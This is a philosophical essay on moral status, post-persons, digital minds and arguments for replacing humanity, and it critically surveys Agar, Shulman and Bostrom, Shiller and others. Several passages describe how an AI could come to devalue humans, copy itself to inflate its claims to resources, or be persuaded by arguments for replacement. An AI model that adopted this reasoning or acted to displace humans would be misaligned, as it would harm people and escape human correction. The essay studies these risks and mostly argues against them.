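Agar first responds to Buchanan's demand for a description by arguing that if a cognitive capacity confers a status, beings without the capacity should not expect to understand it properly. Someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of arithmetic, could work through the main steps of the proof with pencil and paper. In the same way, anyone who fully understood how post-persons reason could reason that way, at least haltingly, and would therefore be a post-person. In *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013), a reply to his critics, Agar similarly argues that mice would be persons if they understood practical reasons well enough to see why persons outrank them.

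Other philosophers think they can describe post-persons. Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, proposes beings who always do what they judge to be right. Humans often fail to do what they know they should, and he thinks overcoming this failure would be enough for a higher moral status. David DeGrazia imagines a population in the year 2145 whose members typically speak ten or more languages, see through their own biases, reach sound moral judgements under pressure and almost never suffer from weakness of will.

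Buchanan answered DeGrazia that such beings would be more admirable than us but would not have a higher status. DeGrazia thinks a large enough difference in degree can amount to a difference in kind. He argued that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable for what it does, but nobody thinks this makes it a person, and post-persons might see humans as slightly accountable in the same way. Buchanan denied that dogs are accountable at all, and in his reply, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), DeGrazia granted that Buchanan had made a decent case. This weakens the parallel, because if dogs have none of the capacity and humans have some, the difference between humans and post-persons is not like the difference between dogs and humans.

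Agar acknowledges that his explanation would work equally well if there were no higher status to describe, so he adds an inductive argument. We know of three levels of status: rocks, which have none; sentient animals such as sheep; and persons. Practical reasoning has no obvious upper limit. Agar thinks it is like mathematics, where there will always be more to discover, and unlike English, which a speaker could in principle know completely because a finite community of speakers settles what counts as English. Since the narrow range of mental capacity we know of contains three levels, it would be surprising if the unlimited range above us held no more. He compares this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which extrapolates from a single inhabited planet, whereas he has three cases.

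Rocks, sheep and persons are only three cases, and what they have in common may not support inferring a fourth level of moral status. Sheep outrank rocks because sheep can feel, and on the Kantian view persons outrank sheep because persons can respond to reasons. Each step involves a new kind of capacity, so we could expect a fourth level only if another new kind appears, and nobody knows whether one will. Michael Hauskeller makes a related objection. He regards talk of moral status as mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. A rock has no status because it cannot feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt it. If he is right, we cannot infer a higher status from the lower ones. We would have to find out what the new beings could do and then ask why it mattered.

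DeGrazia would prefer to abandon levels of moral status. On what he calls the Interests Model, all sentient beings have equal moral status, and differences in treatment come from differences in what is at stake for them. Suppose that four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four. DeGrazia agrees that the dog should go overboard, but he thinks this could be because the dog would lose less by dying, not because it has a lower status.

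DeGrazia sees it as an advantage of the model that baseline humans would not have a lower status than posthumans. Douglas replied that this equality might do humans little good. Posthumans could have more interests than humans, and stronger ones, so a hospital might rightly deny humans basic care to give posthumans sophisticated treatments. Douglas added that people who choose a theory because it protects their own position are guilty of the bias that DeGrazia wants to avoid.

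### Whether to take an enhanced being's word for it

Humans could not check a claim to higher status themselves, so Agar proposes that they defer to beings who could, provided those beings are sincere. In the same way, he believes that 0.999… equals 1 because better mathematicians tell him so, even though he finds it absurd. He also draws on the philosopher Michael Smith's view that true moral claims are those people would accept if they were ideally rational and fully informed. Enhanced beings would be closer to that ideal than we are, and Agar expects them to conclude that they outrank us.

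David Wasserman questions both steps, and doubts that expertise can settle moral disputes as it settles mathematical ones. Smith's examples of moral progress are the slow agreements people reached about slavery, democracy and the rights of workers and women. Wasserman accepts that there has been such progress, but thinks it gives little support to the idea that much cleverer beings would settle moral questions by expertise. Smith's examples also suggest a difficulty for Agar, because in each the people who were looked down on were right to reject the mistaken judgement of those who thought they ranked higher.

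The beings in DeGrazia's story disagree with one another. Some think that they alone have the strongest protection, while others think that all persons share it, or that all sentient beings count equally. Humans therefore could not settle the question by deferring to them. Even if the beings all agreed that they alone had the strongest protection, humans would still have to judge whether they were sincere, since the claim would be very convenient for them.

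Rakić defends a much more extreme form of deference. He argues that morally enhanced beings make better moral judgements than we do, so if they decided to annihilate humanity, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to survive. But better judgement overall does not guarantee that any one decision is right. A stronger chess player generally makes better moves than a weaker one, but can still blunder. Agar himself says that enhanced beings could make mistakes. Their better judgement would be a reason to listen to them very seriously, but if they were wrong about annihilating humanity, the mistake could not be reversed.

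### Emergencies and opportunities

Agar then asks what post-persons could do to ordinary persons without wronging them. He sets aside abuse of power by imagining a society in which post-persons treat ordinary persons exactly as they deserve.

In a supreme emergency, where someone must die to prevent a disaster, ordinary persons would be sacrificed before post-persons. For example, it might be acceptable to let a few workers at a nuclear power plant die to save a town, and if some of the workers were post-persons, the ordinary ones would be sacrificed first. But such emergencies are rare, and humans might accept the risk in return for the wealth and knowledge that post-persons would bring.

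Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a large benefit instead of preventing a disaster. These are much more common. People kill animals for food and perform painful experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. No one may do this to a human research subject, however many patients it would help, but it is unclear whether that rule would still protect humans if post-persons existed.

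Whether humans would keep their protection against being sacrificed for others' benefit if post-persons appeared depends on why persons have it. If they have it because they are capable of practical reason, humans would keep it, since they would have that capacity whoever else came to exist. If they have it because they have the highest status of anyone involved, humans would lose it as soon as a post-person appeared. Agar prefers the second explanation, again on inductive grounds. He reasons that it is permissible to feed carrots to rabbits and to experiment on monkeys for the sake of people, so it seems that higher beings may generally benefit at the expense of lower ones.

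These examples do not favour either explanation. Someone who thinks practical reason is what protects humans would also expect it to be permissible to use carrots and monkeys, because neither has practical reason in Kant's sense. Agar would need a case in which it is acceptable to benefit a higher being by sacrificing one that has practical reason, and no such case exists yet.

If Agar is right, though, post-persons could use humans in alarming ways. Those descended from humans might find humans ideal subjects for medical research, for the same reason that doctors use monkeys. Agar also mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all matter and energy into a medium for thought, which could include human bodies. This part of the argument comes closest to describing human extinction, since beings entitled to use everything would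 have no reason to leave humans a habitat.

Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar replied that the known differences, between rocks and sheep and between sheep and people, are large and affect everyday treatment. McMahan uses numbers to show that a higher status could be only slightly higher, and the inductive argument does not establish how large the next difference in status would be.

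Jesse Gray, a philosopher at Colorado State University, argues that enhancement would lower a being's moral claims instead of raising them. He expects the enhanced to gain direct control over their mental states, perhaps through implants that stimulate particular brain cells with light. He imagines two hospitals that each have a willing organ donor, but only one uses anaesthetics. The organ should come from that hospital, because its donor would suffer less. A posthuman who could switch off pain and dread would also suffer less than an ordinary person. Gray therefore argues that ordinary people should board the lifeboats first on a sinking ship, because they would feel the terror and the freezing water. He concludes that beings more susceptible to harm have higher moral status.

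The hospital case shows that pain is a reason to choose one donor over another, but not that the ability to avoid pain lowers anyone's status. Killing a patient under general anaesthetic would be just as wrong, although she feels neither pain nor fear. Death also harms someone by taking away the life they would have had, and a posthuman with centuries ahead would lose a great deal. Gray answers that the enhanced would already have experienced more in the same number of years, so the others should have their turn. That may be a fair rule for filling lifeboats, but it depends on how much life each has already had and has little to do with vulnerability.

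### Whether creating post-persons would be wrong

Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, because their needs would take precedence over ours and nobody is obliged to bring such needs into existence. He also doubts that humans would receive enough in return. By analogy, rhesus monkeys contribute to research on Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for a resulting treatment.

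Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, argues that this comparison is flawed. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumed that post-persons would never mistreat humans. A fair comparison would be with a world in which people had always treated monkeys as morality requires. Monkeys might not be worse off in that world, especially if morality required people to compensate them for any harm.

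Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, objects that something can be bad for ordinary persons without being bad overall, because post-persons might gain more than ordinary persons lose. Douglas illustrates this with a godlike observer who could add people to a world that has only animals. Adding people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, so it is not obvious that the observer should refrain. Neither philosopher argues for human extinction, but people who favour replacing humans use similar reasoning, and the humans who were replaced would still be harmed even if the outcome were better overall.

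Buchanan is more hopeful. If post-persons were morally much better than us, they might solve many of our problems, and they would understand why we value running our own lives. He thinks it could then be worth giving up first place, provided that humanity could avoid an intermediate stage with beings who were powerful but not yet good enough. Rakić expects morally enhanced beings to be even more reluctant to wipe out humans than people are to wipe out chimpanzees, partly because they would owe their existence to us. Both hopes depend on moral improvement keeping pace with intelligence, which a higher status based on intelligence alone would not ensure.

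### A lower status is still a status

Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, places moral status on a scale from zero for rocks to one for persons, with sentient animals in between. He argues that people who accept a Kantian threshold should expect post-persons to take the top position and humans to drop to partial status. Humans would then be easier to sacrifice, a problem he calls the inequality of immunity. He proposes strengthening protections for lower-status beings now, before humans are among them.

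Even on this pessimistic account, humans have partial moral status, so they still count in their own right and anyone who harms them needs a justification. Agar's post-persons would sacrifice humans for significant benefits, but they would have to consider the human losses first. The dam builders never considered the squirrels' losses. They could have ranked squirrels far below people and still moved them out of the valley, or at least estimated how many would drown.

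A low status reduces *v*, the largest share of its resources that an agent would give up for humans. Suppose that a posthuman civilisation would give up a tenth of its resources to save an equally large population of its own kind, and that it counts a human for one thousandth as much as one of its own members. It might then give up one ten-thousandth of its resources to save humanity. If keeping humans alive took a billionth of its resources, as in the low estimates for AI systems, that would be 100,000 times the amount needed. The civilisation would let humans die only if it counted them for less than one hundred-millionth as much as its own members. None of the philosophers in this debate has argued for a difference of that size. The ranking argument therefore leads to indifference only with a further assumption, such as that keeping humans alive would take far more resources or that the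 civilisation habitually ignores beings of low rank.

### Justified or merely likely

Robert Sparrow thinks people should fear such a habit. In *The Perils of Post-Persons* (2012) he agrees with Agar that creating post-persons would be foolish, but argues that the most important question is whether they would be likely to sacrifice us, not whether they would be justified in doing so. Humans treat animals appallingly even though most people agree that animal suffering matters. They also exploit great apes, some of which have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do. Sparrow suspects that this is more than a failure to live up to a principle. People may define "the human" partly by contrast with "the animal", so that being able to mistreat animals helps mark who belongs to the higher group.

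A similar habit among posthumans could leave humans with very little protection, whatever their true status. The human record may not predict well how other beings would behave, but Sparrow's argument applies more directly to posthumans, who might inherit the human tendency to form exclusive groups, than to AI systems, which need not have it.

He also thinks that Buchanan's threshold is less secure than it looks, because what people count as reasoning depends on human needs and on how humans live. Adults do not treat young children as full participants in moral argument, although children can give and follow some reasons. Beings who lived for 100,000 years might think that humans cannot hold a thought long enough to reason properly. Beings who communicated directly from brain to brain might struggle to recognise human speech as making moral claims. Either could accept the moral equality assumption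 and still conclude that humans are not persons.

If humans can respond to reasons, posthumans or AIs that dismissed human arguments as noise would be making a mistake. Newly made uploads and AI systems trained on human writing could not easily make it and would have less excuse, because the uploads would remember being human and the AI systems can follow human arguments. The mistake seems more likely among posthumans many generations removed from us, who might not have needed to talk to a baseline human for centuries.

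### Schwitzgebel's three routes

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, extends the debate to AI systems and describes three ways in which a being might come to matter more than a human. (He uses "moral standing" for what Buchanan calls moral status.)

A being might have much more of whatever capacity a moral theory values, such as the capacity for pleasure and pain, for rational thought, or for friendship, work and creative play. But people do not usually give extra moral weight to humans who feel more intensely or think more clearly, so these theories seem to need a threshold above which everyone is equal. Schwitzgebel sees two ways such a being could still matter more than a human. The difference might be so great that it becomes a difference in kind, as DeGrazia suggested. Or the being might have the same formal status as a human but deserve more weight in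 practice, just as utilitarians put humans before mice because humans have richer experiences.

A being might instead have some capacity that humans lack entirely and cannot imagine. A sea turtle can feel pain but will never understand cryptocurrency, and there may be things that humans are likewise unable to understand. This resembles Agar's argument, but Schwitzgebel says only that he is not sure it is impossible. Someone who thinks that moral status depends on a single thing, such as the capacity for pleasure, can reject the idea outright. But those who think moral status depends on several things have no clear reason to suppose that humans have all of them.

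The last route does not require a better mind. The rule that each person counts once works only if we can tell how many persons there are. AI persons, if any ever exist, might split, merge, overlap or back themselves up. Schwitzgebel imagines one that can divide into a hundred copies at will and later recombine some or all of them. It could deserve as much consideration as one person, a hundred, or some number in between, and he thinks there may be no definite answer.

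Uploads could raise the same difficulty, but genetically enhanced humans would not, because each has only one body. The difficulty arises only for beings with moral standing, since a hundred copies of a program that does not matter morally would still not matter. But if the copies did count separately, an AI no more intelligent than a human could multiply its claim to land or energy by copying itself before anyone allocated those resources.

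## Adding up welfare when other minds have more of it

Suppose the dam engineers had been fair and had added up the welfare of every creature the project would affect, giving no extra weight to rank or species. They might well have moved the squirrels, but they might also have found that the new lake would hold so many fish and midges that it was worth flooding the valley even if the families couldn't get out.

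Such an agent does care about humans, and it would not flood the valley if someone showed it that fish and midges feel nothing. Humans lose because other beings have more welfare in total, or can get more of it from the same land and energy. Those beings don't have to be post-persons. The total may still favor them even if they have far lower moral status than humans, as a midge might, or if no being has higher status than any other.

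The reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. The second is that welfare can be added across individuals, so that enough small benefits outweigh one large loss. Classical utilitarians accept both. Many other people like the first but become uneasy about the second once the numbers get large.

### Insects by the billion billion

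The numbers get large very quickly with insects. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, review three recent books on what people owe to animals and machines, and begin with two premises. The first is that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The second is that many insects have at least one millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so their combined capacity would be

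10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³

or as much as ten trillion humans, over a thousand times the number alive. The well-being of insects might then be our highest ethical priority.

The figure of one millionth is a guess, but insects would still slightly outweigh humanity at one billionth. The conclusion also holds if we doubt that insects feel anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a citizens' panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its numbers, its likely degree of feeling and the chance that it feels anything at all. If that chance is only 10% for insects, the panel would have about a hundred insect representatives for every human one.

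Adding up welfare across individuals is easier to challenge than the estimates of how much each one has. If a runaway trolley were about to destroy a colony of ten million ants, you might be able to save them only by diverting it towards your neighbour. If each ant counts for a millionth of a human, the colony counts for ten people, so adding up welfare implies that you should kill your neighbour. Hardly anyone would, and some philosophers think they are right to refuse, because tiny harms to many individuals never add up to something as bad as one person's death, just as no number of mild headaches would justify killing someone to prevent them. If these philosophers are right, no number of insects would justify killing the neighbour.

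A large capacity for feeling could also be mostly a capacity to suffer. If Horta is right about animals that produce thousands of young, an agent that cared about insects might want fewer of them. Jeff Sebo, who wrote one of the three books, accepts what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion" that, all else being equal, we should choose ants over humans if we had to pick one and the ants would have more pleasure in total. But he takes the possibility of mostly suffering seriously, noting how many insects die young, and he thinks humans may be useful as stewards who could one day create far more happy beings than exist now.

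That would keep humans alive only as long as they were useful. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a world where people live modestly as janitors on a planet covered with server farms, which have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs. As far as they can see, Sebo's principles would permit this world.

Their second pair of premises is directly about AI and doesn't require adding up pleasure. The first premise is that beings that can consciously deliberate about what to do at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights. The second is that AI systems will soon be able to do this. Many people who reject utilitarianism accept something like the first premise. Equal rights for AIs could leave humans much worse off if there were many AIs and their desires conflicted with those of humans.

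Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong decline to say what we should conclude. Logically, a reader can either accept the premises and give humans a much lower priority, or reject a premise because they find that result absurd. For extinction, though, it matters who is reasoning. The result seems absurd to humans partly because they are the ones who lose, and a posthuman or an AI that accepted the same premises might see nothing absurd about it.

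### Minds that live well on less

Unlike insects, digital minds might have a say in who gets the land, and people could build them to need very little. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status, and almost none of their argument relies on super-patients.

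"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which a digital mind could do better than a human. For example, software can be copied as fast as hardware can be supplied, so a digital population could grow in months by as much as a human one grows in centuries. A digital mind also needs no farmland and does not fall ill or grow old. In one of the paper's illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. With enough hardware, a digital mind could also run thousands of times faster than a brain and fit thousands of years of experience into one year.

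Other ways a mind could have more welfare than a human depend on what makes a life go well. If it is pleasure, Shulman and Bostrom think evolution has probably left humans with a poor range of feeling, because intense pain was more useful than equally intense pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance to reproduce, while no single meal improves its chances by nearly as much. Someone designing a digital mind would not have to copy that range. If a good life means getting what you want, a designer could build minds with desires that are easily satisfied, such as for there to be at least fourteen stars. Theories that also value friendship, knowledge or achievement would seem to favour digital minds too, since they could sustain more friendships for longer and would not lose interest in difficult projects.

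The example of the fourteen stars gives us as much reason to doubt the theory as to build the mind. Few people would think that a being with only that wish had a magnificent life, and some philosophers exclude such preferences for this reason. But the resources a mind needs do not depend on any particular theory of welfare. If a digital mind can have a life as good as a human's and needs fewer resources to run, the same resources will support more good lives.

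*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly objects that the paper conflates super-beneficiaries with large numbers of copies. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual that gains more from resources than any human could, whereas cheap copying produces many individuals, none of whom need gain more than a human does. People who refuse to add up small benefits across individuals can reject the claims of a crowd, but they would find it harder to reject the claim of one mind that stood to lose a thousand times as much as they did.

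Most of these advantages come from being software, so uploads share them with AIs. Genetically enhanced people would still have to eat and spend years raising each child. They might be much happier than unenhanced humans, but raising and supporting them could hardly take far fewer resources.

### Why it doesn't help that humans are cheap to keep

Christiano argues that even a weak preference could save humans. That argument does not apply to an agent that wants as much welfare as possible and does not care who has it.

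Suppose that humans need an amount of resources *r*, that the agent controls *R* in total, and that digital minds get *k* times as much welfare as humans from each unit. The cost of sparing humans is then *c* = *r*/*R*. As before, *v* = *H*/*T*, the welfare that humans get from *r* divided by what the agent could produce for digital minds with everything it has. Since *T* = *kHR*/*r*,

*v* = *r*/(*kR*) = *c*/*k*

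When *k* is more than 1, *v* can never exceed *c*. If digital minds are 120 times as efficient, *v* is 120 times too small, whether the agent controls one planet or a billion galaxies. A richer agent needs a smaller share of its wealth to keep humans alive, but human welfare is also a smaller share of total welfare by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

An AI that cared mostly about paperclips and slightly about people might therefore be safer for humans than one that cared about everybody equally. The calculation assumes that the agent treats a death as only a loss of welfare, which it can make up by creating someone else. If it thought killing was wrong in itself, or cared about humans in particular, *v* would be higher.

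### Terms for sharing

Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend that humans give everything away, though they say a simple utilitarian would have to. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the most welfare, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. For ordinary human purposes, it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. They think people who are unsure which moral view is right should find this compromise attractive while nobody yet knows who will hold power.

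The split would be hard to maintain. If a country counted digital minds as citizens and paid every citizen the same basic income, the payment would shrink as the minds multiplied, until it could no longer feed a human. If officials instead spent the money wherever it bought the most life, they would fund digital minds first, because a year of life for a digital mind would cost less than a day for a human. Digital minds would also soon have most of the votes, so they could change the rules.

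Shulman and Bostrom consider limits on copying. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict it, perhaps by requiring parents to put up enough money for each child. People who copied themselves might have to share a single vote with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be fair to humans with these abilities, they could be fair to digital minds. They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. This is less clearly fair, since most people would object to parents who engineered their children to be content with a smaller inheritance. One difference is that those parents would be interfering with their child's nature, whereas whoever builds an AI must give it some preferences.

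A utilitarian could instead try changing how the total works. Suppose that each group's welfare adds less and less to the value of the world as the group becomes better off, so that value depends on the square root of human welfare plus the square root of digital welfare. If humans receive a share *x* of all resources, the best division is the one that maximises

√*x* + √(*k*(1 − *x*))

which gives humans 1/(*k* + 1). With digital minds 1,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.1%, and with minds 10,000 times as efficient they would get about 0.01%, the same figure that Shulman and Bostrom guessed. But a logarithm in place of the square root would give humans half of everything, and it is hard to see what could settle the choice between the two curves except how much one wants humans to have. The method also works only if humans count as a group of their own. If all happy minds belong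 to one group, the best share for humans goes back to zero.

### When moral concern spreads too far

Many people hope that advanced AI will care about all sentient beings, but some writers on AI risk think this could be fatal to humans. An AI might learn from human writing to rank beings by mental capacity, then extend the ranking to minds far above the human level, including ones that do not exist yet but that it knows how to make.

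Its developers might not notice a problem. If they asked it whether to kick a puppy or swat a mosquito, or how much to spend on a hospital, it would answer as a decent person would, because none of the beings in those questions would be superior to humans. The problem would appear once it had the power to create superior beings. If their lives were worth millions of times as much as ours, every year spent looking after humans would be a terrible waste by its standards, and it could stop spending resources on people when others would benefit more.

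On a threshold view, every mind above a certain level of capacity counts the same, so none can outrank a human, but humans could still be outnumbered. If more such minds are better, the most efficient plan is to mass-produce minds that only just reach the threshold. Any capacity beyond that would waste resources, and humans take a lot of resources to support. Letting extra capacity count for a little would not help much, since two modest minds could still be worth more than one with twice the capacity.

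This is a problem for utilitarians who adopt a threshold, but much less of a problem for Buchanan, whose principle concerns how to treat the persons who exist. A Kantian can believe that every person deserves equal respect without believing that anyone should create as many persons as possible.

One response is to give AI systems a commitment to human survival that no moral argument can override, much as a nation defends its people without first asking whether the world would be happier if it lost. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues for nearly the opposite. It proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. The alternative would be to lock in today's values, and a society that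 had done that in 1700 would have locked in slavery. But an AI open to every good argument could also be persuaded by the argument for replacing humans. It may be possible to fix the commitment to human survival and leave nearly everything else open to revision. If 0.01% of all resources is more than enough for people to live on, even someone who expects moral progress to favour digital minds would lose very little by agreeing to this exception.

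### The case for stepping aside

Some people think that making an exception for humans would be a mistake. In *Call for Abstracts*, an invitation to contribute to a journal issue on the subject, Torres (2025) uses "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism" for the view that artificial general intelligence or some other posthuman should replace our species. A philosopher made the most careful argument for replacement in a bioethics journal, before the current enthusiasm for the idea.

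Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every morally important way, but without ageing, cruelty and other human defects. Most people believe it would be wrong to make ourselves slightly richer by ruining the climate for future generations, even though different people will be born depending on what we do. Shiller argues that if we have reason not to make the future much worse for a small gain, we also have reason to accept a small loss to make it much better, whoever ends up living in it. Artificial beings could have much better lives than our descendants would, and could use the Earth's resources more efficiently, so he concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

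Under Shiller's proposal, people would choose to have fewer children, or none, over one or more generations. Nobody would be killed, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. Shiller says only that this would be the good and decent thing to do, and he allows that people may have a right to have children anyway.

He considers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. He replies that people could then design successors with exactly as much imperfection as was good for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the right amount. Others would rather improve humans, but he argues that it is probably easier to start afresh than to repair a body that evolved under other pressures, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. In a footnote, he extends the argument to wild animals, calling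 it about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and replace it with artificial creatures, which would end the suffering in nature.

When discussing the value of diversity, however, Shiller concedes that a token number of humans could live on in small communities, since preserving a species should not require a large population. Humans would then not be extinct. If the point of replacement is to free resources for better lives, a few thousand people in a rich civilisation would use very little of what could be freed, and the argument would support a much smaller humanity more strongly than none at all.

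The claim that the harm would be small is also doubtful. Many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do, from medical research to writing novels, would seem pointless to them if they knew that nobody would come after them. The successors Shiller describes could carry on the research and read the novels, which partly answers this worry, but they would be little comfort to someone who wanted a family.

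Dietrich (2007), in *After The Humans Are Gone*, cares more about how humans behave than about how happy they are. Humans are wiping out other species, and they murder, rape and abuse one another. He thinks these vices evolved and that education cannot remove them, so people should build machines with only the good parts of human nature and then "exit, stage left". The biology is the weak part of his argument, because scientists have heavily criticised the theory of rape he relies on, and a tendency that evolved can still respond to laws and customs. For example, murder rates differ more than tenfold between countries whose people have the same evolutionary past.

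Peter Singer goes less far, writing in his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do* that replacing our species with another form of conscious intelligent life is "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". If most of the value at stake lies in the distant future, as Bostrom and Derek Parfit believe, then killing everyone now alive would destroy only a very small part of what could be lost. Singer thinks the main question about AI is whether it will promote the well-being of all sentient beings, including itself, rather than whether it will be friendly to us. He compares this with the evolution of human intelligence, which was bad for chimpanzees but may have been good overall. He is describing what follows from impartiality and does not call for anyone to be replaced.

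Some current advocates sound much more enthusiastic. Richard Sutton, whom the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel introduced in 2025 as a founding father of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does), has described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he writes that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that they may eventually succeed us. His objection to treating them as slaves deserves an answer if the systems can be wronged. But even if the change is inevitable, that doesn't show that anyone should welcome it, because plenty of inevitable things are bad.

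Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium he organised on this idea. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the attendees that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella called him brave for coming. The cosmologist Martin Rees made consciousness a condition for replacement in an interview that Faggella titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

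Shiller's argument depends on that condition. A system could outdo humans at science and engineering without feeling anything, and if it replaced us there would be no welfare left to add up. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. Even someone completely convinced by the argument would be reckless to hand over the planet on a guess, since waiting a few centuries for better evidence would be a short delay compared with the millions of years at stake.

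### Dying, being gone and being succeeded

People who argue about replacement often mean different things by extinction. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) separates Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. The process could involve eight billion violent deaths or none. Nearly everyone agrees the deaths would be terrible. Some philosophers think they would be the only bad thing about extinction, so the end of humanity would not be bad if everybody freely decided not to have children. Others think most of the loss comes afterwards. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live over the next ten million years, and on this second view it would be far worse for those people never to exist than for everyone alive today to die.

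Happy successors would affect these two judgements differently. They would do nothing for the people who died. If an AI killed everyone and filled the galaxy with happy minds, it would still have murdered eight billion people, and the victims would have the same complaint as if it had left the galaxy lifeless. Singer's remark about a small part of the total value is compatible with the killing being the worst crime in history.

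Successors could make up for Sagan's missing trillions, though, if what matters about those people is their happiness. But people also value things that a happier species would not provide, such as human families, human jokes and people who can still read Homer as humans do. Torres points out that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about the best future. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI that had killed every human being. Two people can therefore both say they want to prevent human extinction when one of them would be content with a world without humans. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that whether we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which in turn depends on what we value about humans.

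Other critics of replacement deny that we have any duty to create happy beings. Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. On such person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. They imply that we have no duty to build a digital mind, because a mind that never exists is not worse off, and that we have a duty not to build one if doing so would harm people already alive.

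A strict person-affecting view blocks Shiller's argument, but it also implies that we have no reason to protect the climate for people who will be born only if we act in a certain way, and most people find that hard to believe. Milder versions give existing people extra weight, which a large enough number of digital minds could outweigh. These views also give no reason to prefer human children to artificial ones, since neither exists yet.

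Person-affecting views also stop protecting humans once digital minds exist. As Shulman and Bostrom note, those minds would then be existing individuals whose lives could go better or worse. A digital mind could use extra hardware to run faster and experience more years of life in the same time, so it could gain almost without limit from the resources humans have. Person-affecting views therefore help humans only by giving a reason not to create such minds.

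### Taking one's own side

Most parents would save their own child before two strangers, and few people think worse of them for it. Perhaps humans may likewise favour humanity without showing that humans are better or happier than other beings. Bernard Williams defended this view in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?", and that anyone who wondered whether to help the aliens because their reasons were good would have misunderstood the situation.

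The obvious worry is that racists have asked the same question. Shulman and Bostrom urge anyone who argues this way to think hard about the groups that people have oppressed in the name of loyalty to their own kind. They also consider basing partiality on shared social life instead of species, as states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. But that would not reliably favour humans, because someone might have closer ties to an AI they had worked with for ten years than to a stranger on another continent.

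Williams's defence seems strongest when survival is at stake. Refusing to die so that others can be happier is very different from enslaving them or taking their land. A person may refuse to give up both kidneys to save two strangers without being prejudiced against them. Similarly, humans could grant digital minds equal moral status and still refuse to go extinct for their benefit.

But any right to favour one's own kind would extend to other kinds of minds too. It gives people a reason not to build their replacements and to resist others who try, but it gives an AI civilisation no reason to spare humans, and might even excuse it for putting other AIs first. Posthumans offer more hope because uploads and enhanced people might think of baseline humans as family. This would protect humans only if the loyalty lasted, and few people today feel much loyalty to the other species descended from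 their ape ancestors.

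## Morality as agreement between parties who need each other

An agent with no loyalty to humans might still keep its agreements with them if it gained by doing so. Some philosophers think all justice rests on such bargains. People refrain from robbing and killing one another because everyone is safer and richer when they all do. If that is the whole basis of justice, nobody owes justice to a being that can neither help nor harm them, no matter how clever it is or how much it can suffer. Squirrels are in that position now, and humans could end up in it too.

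### Creatures too weak to resist

David Hume described this position in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species living among us that could reason but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. Hume thought our humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." On his account, people keep rules of property because they find them useful, and the strong would have no use for rules that protected such creatures.

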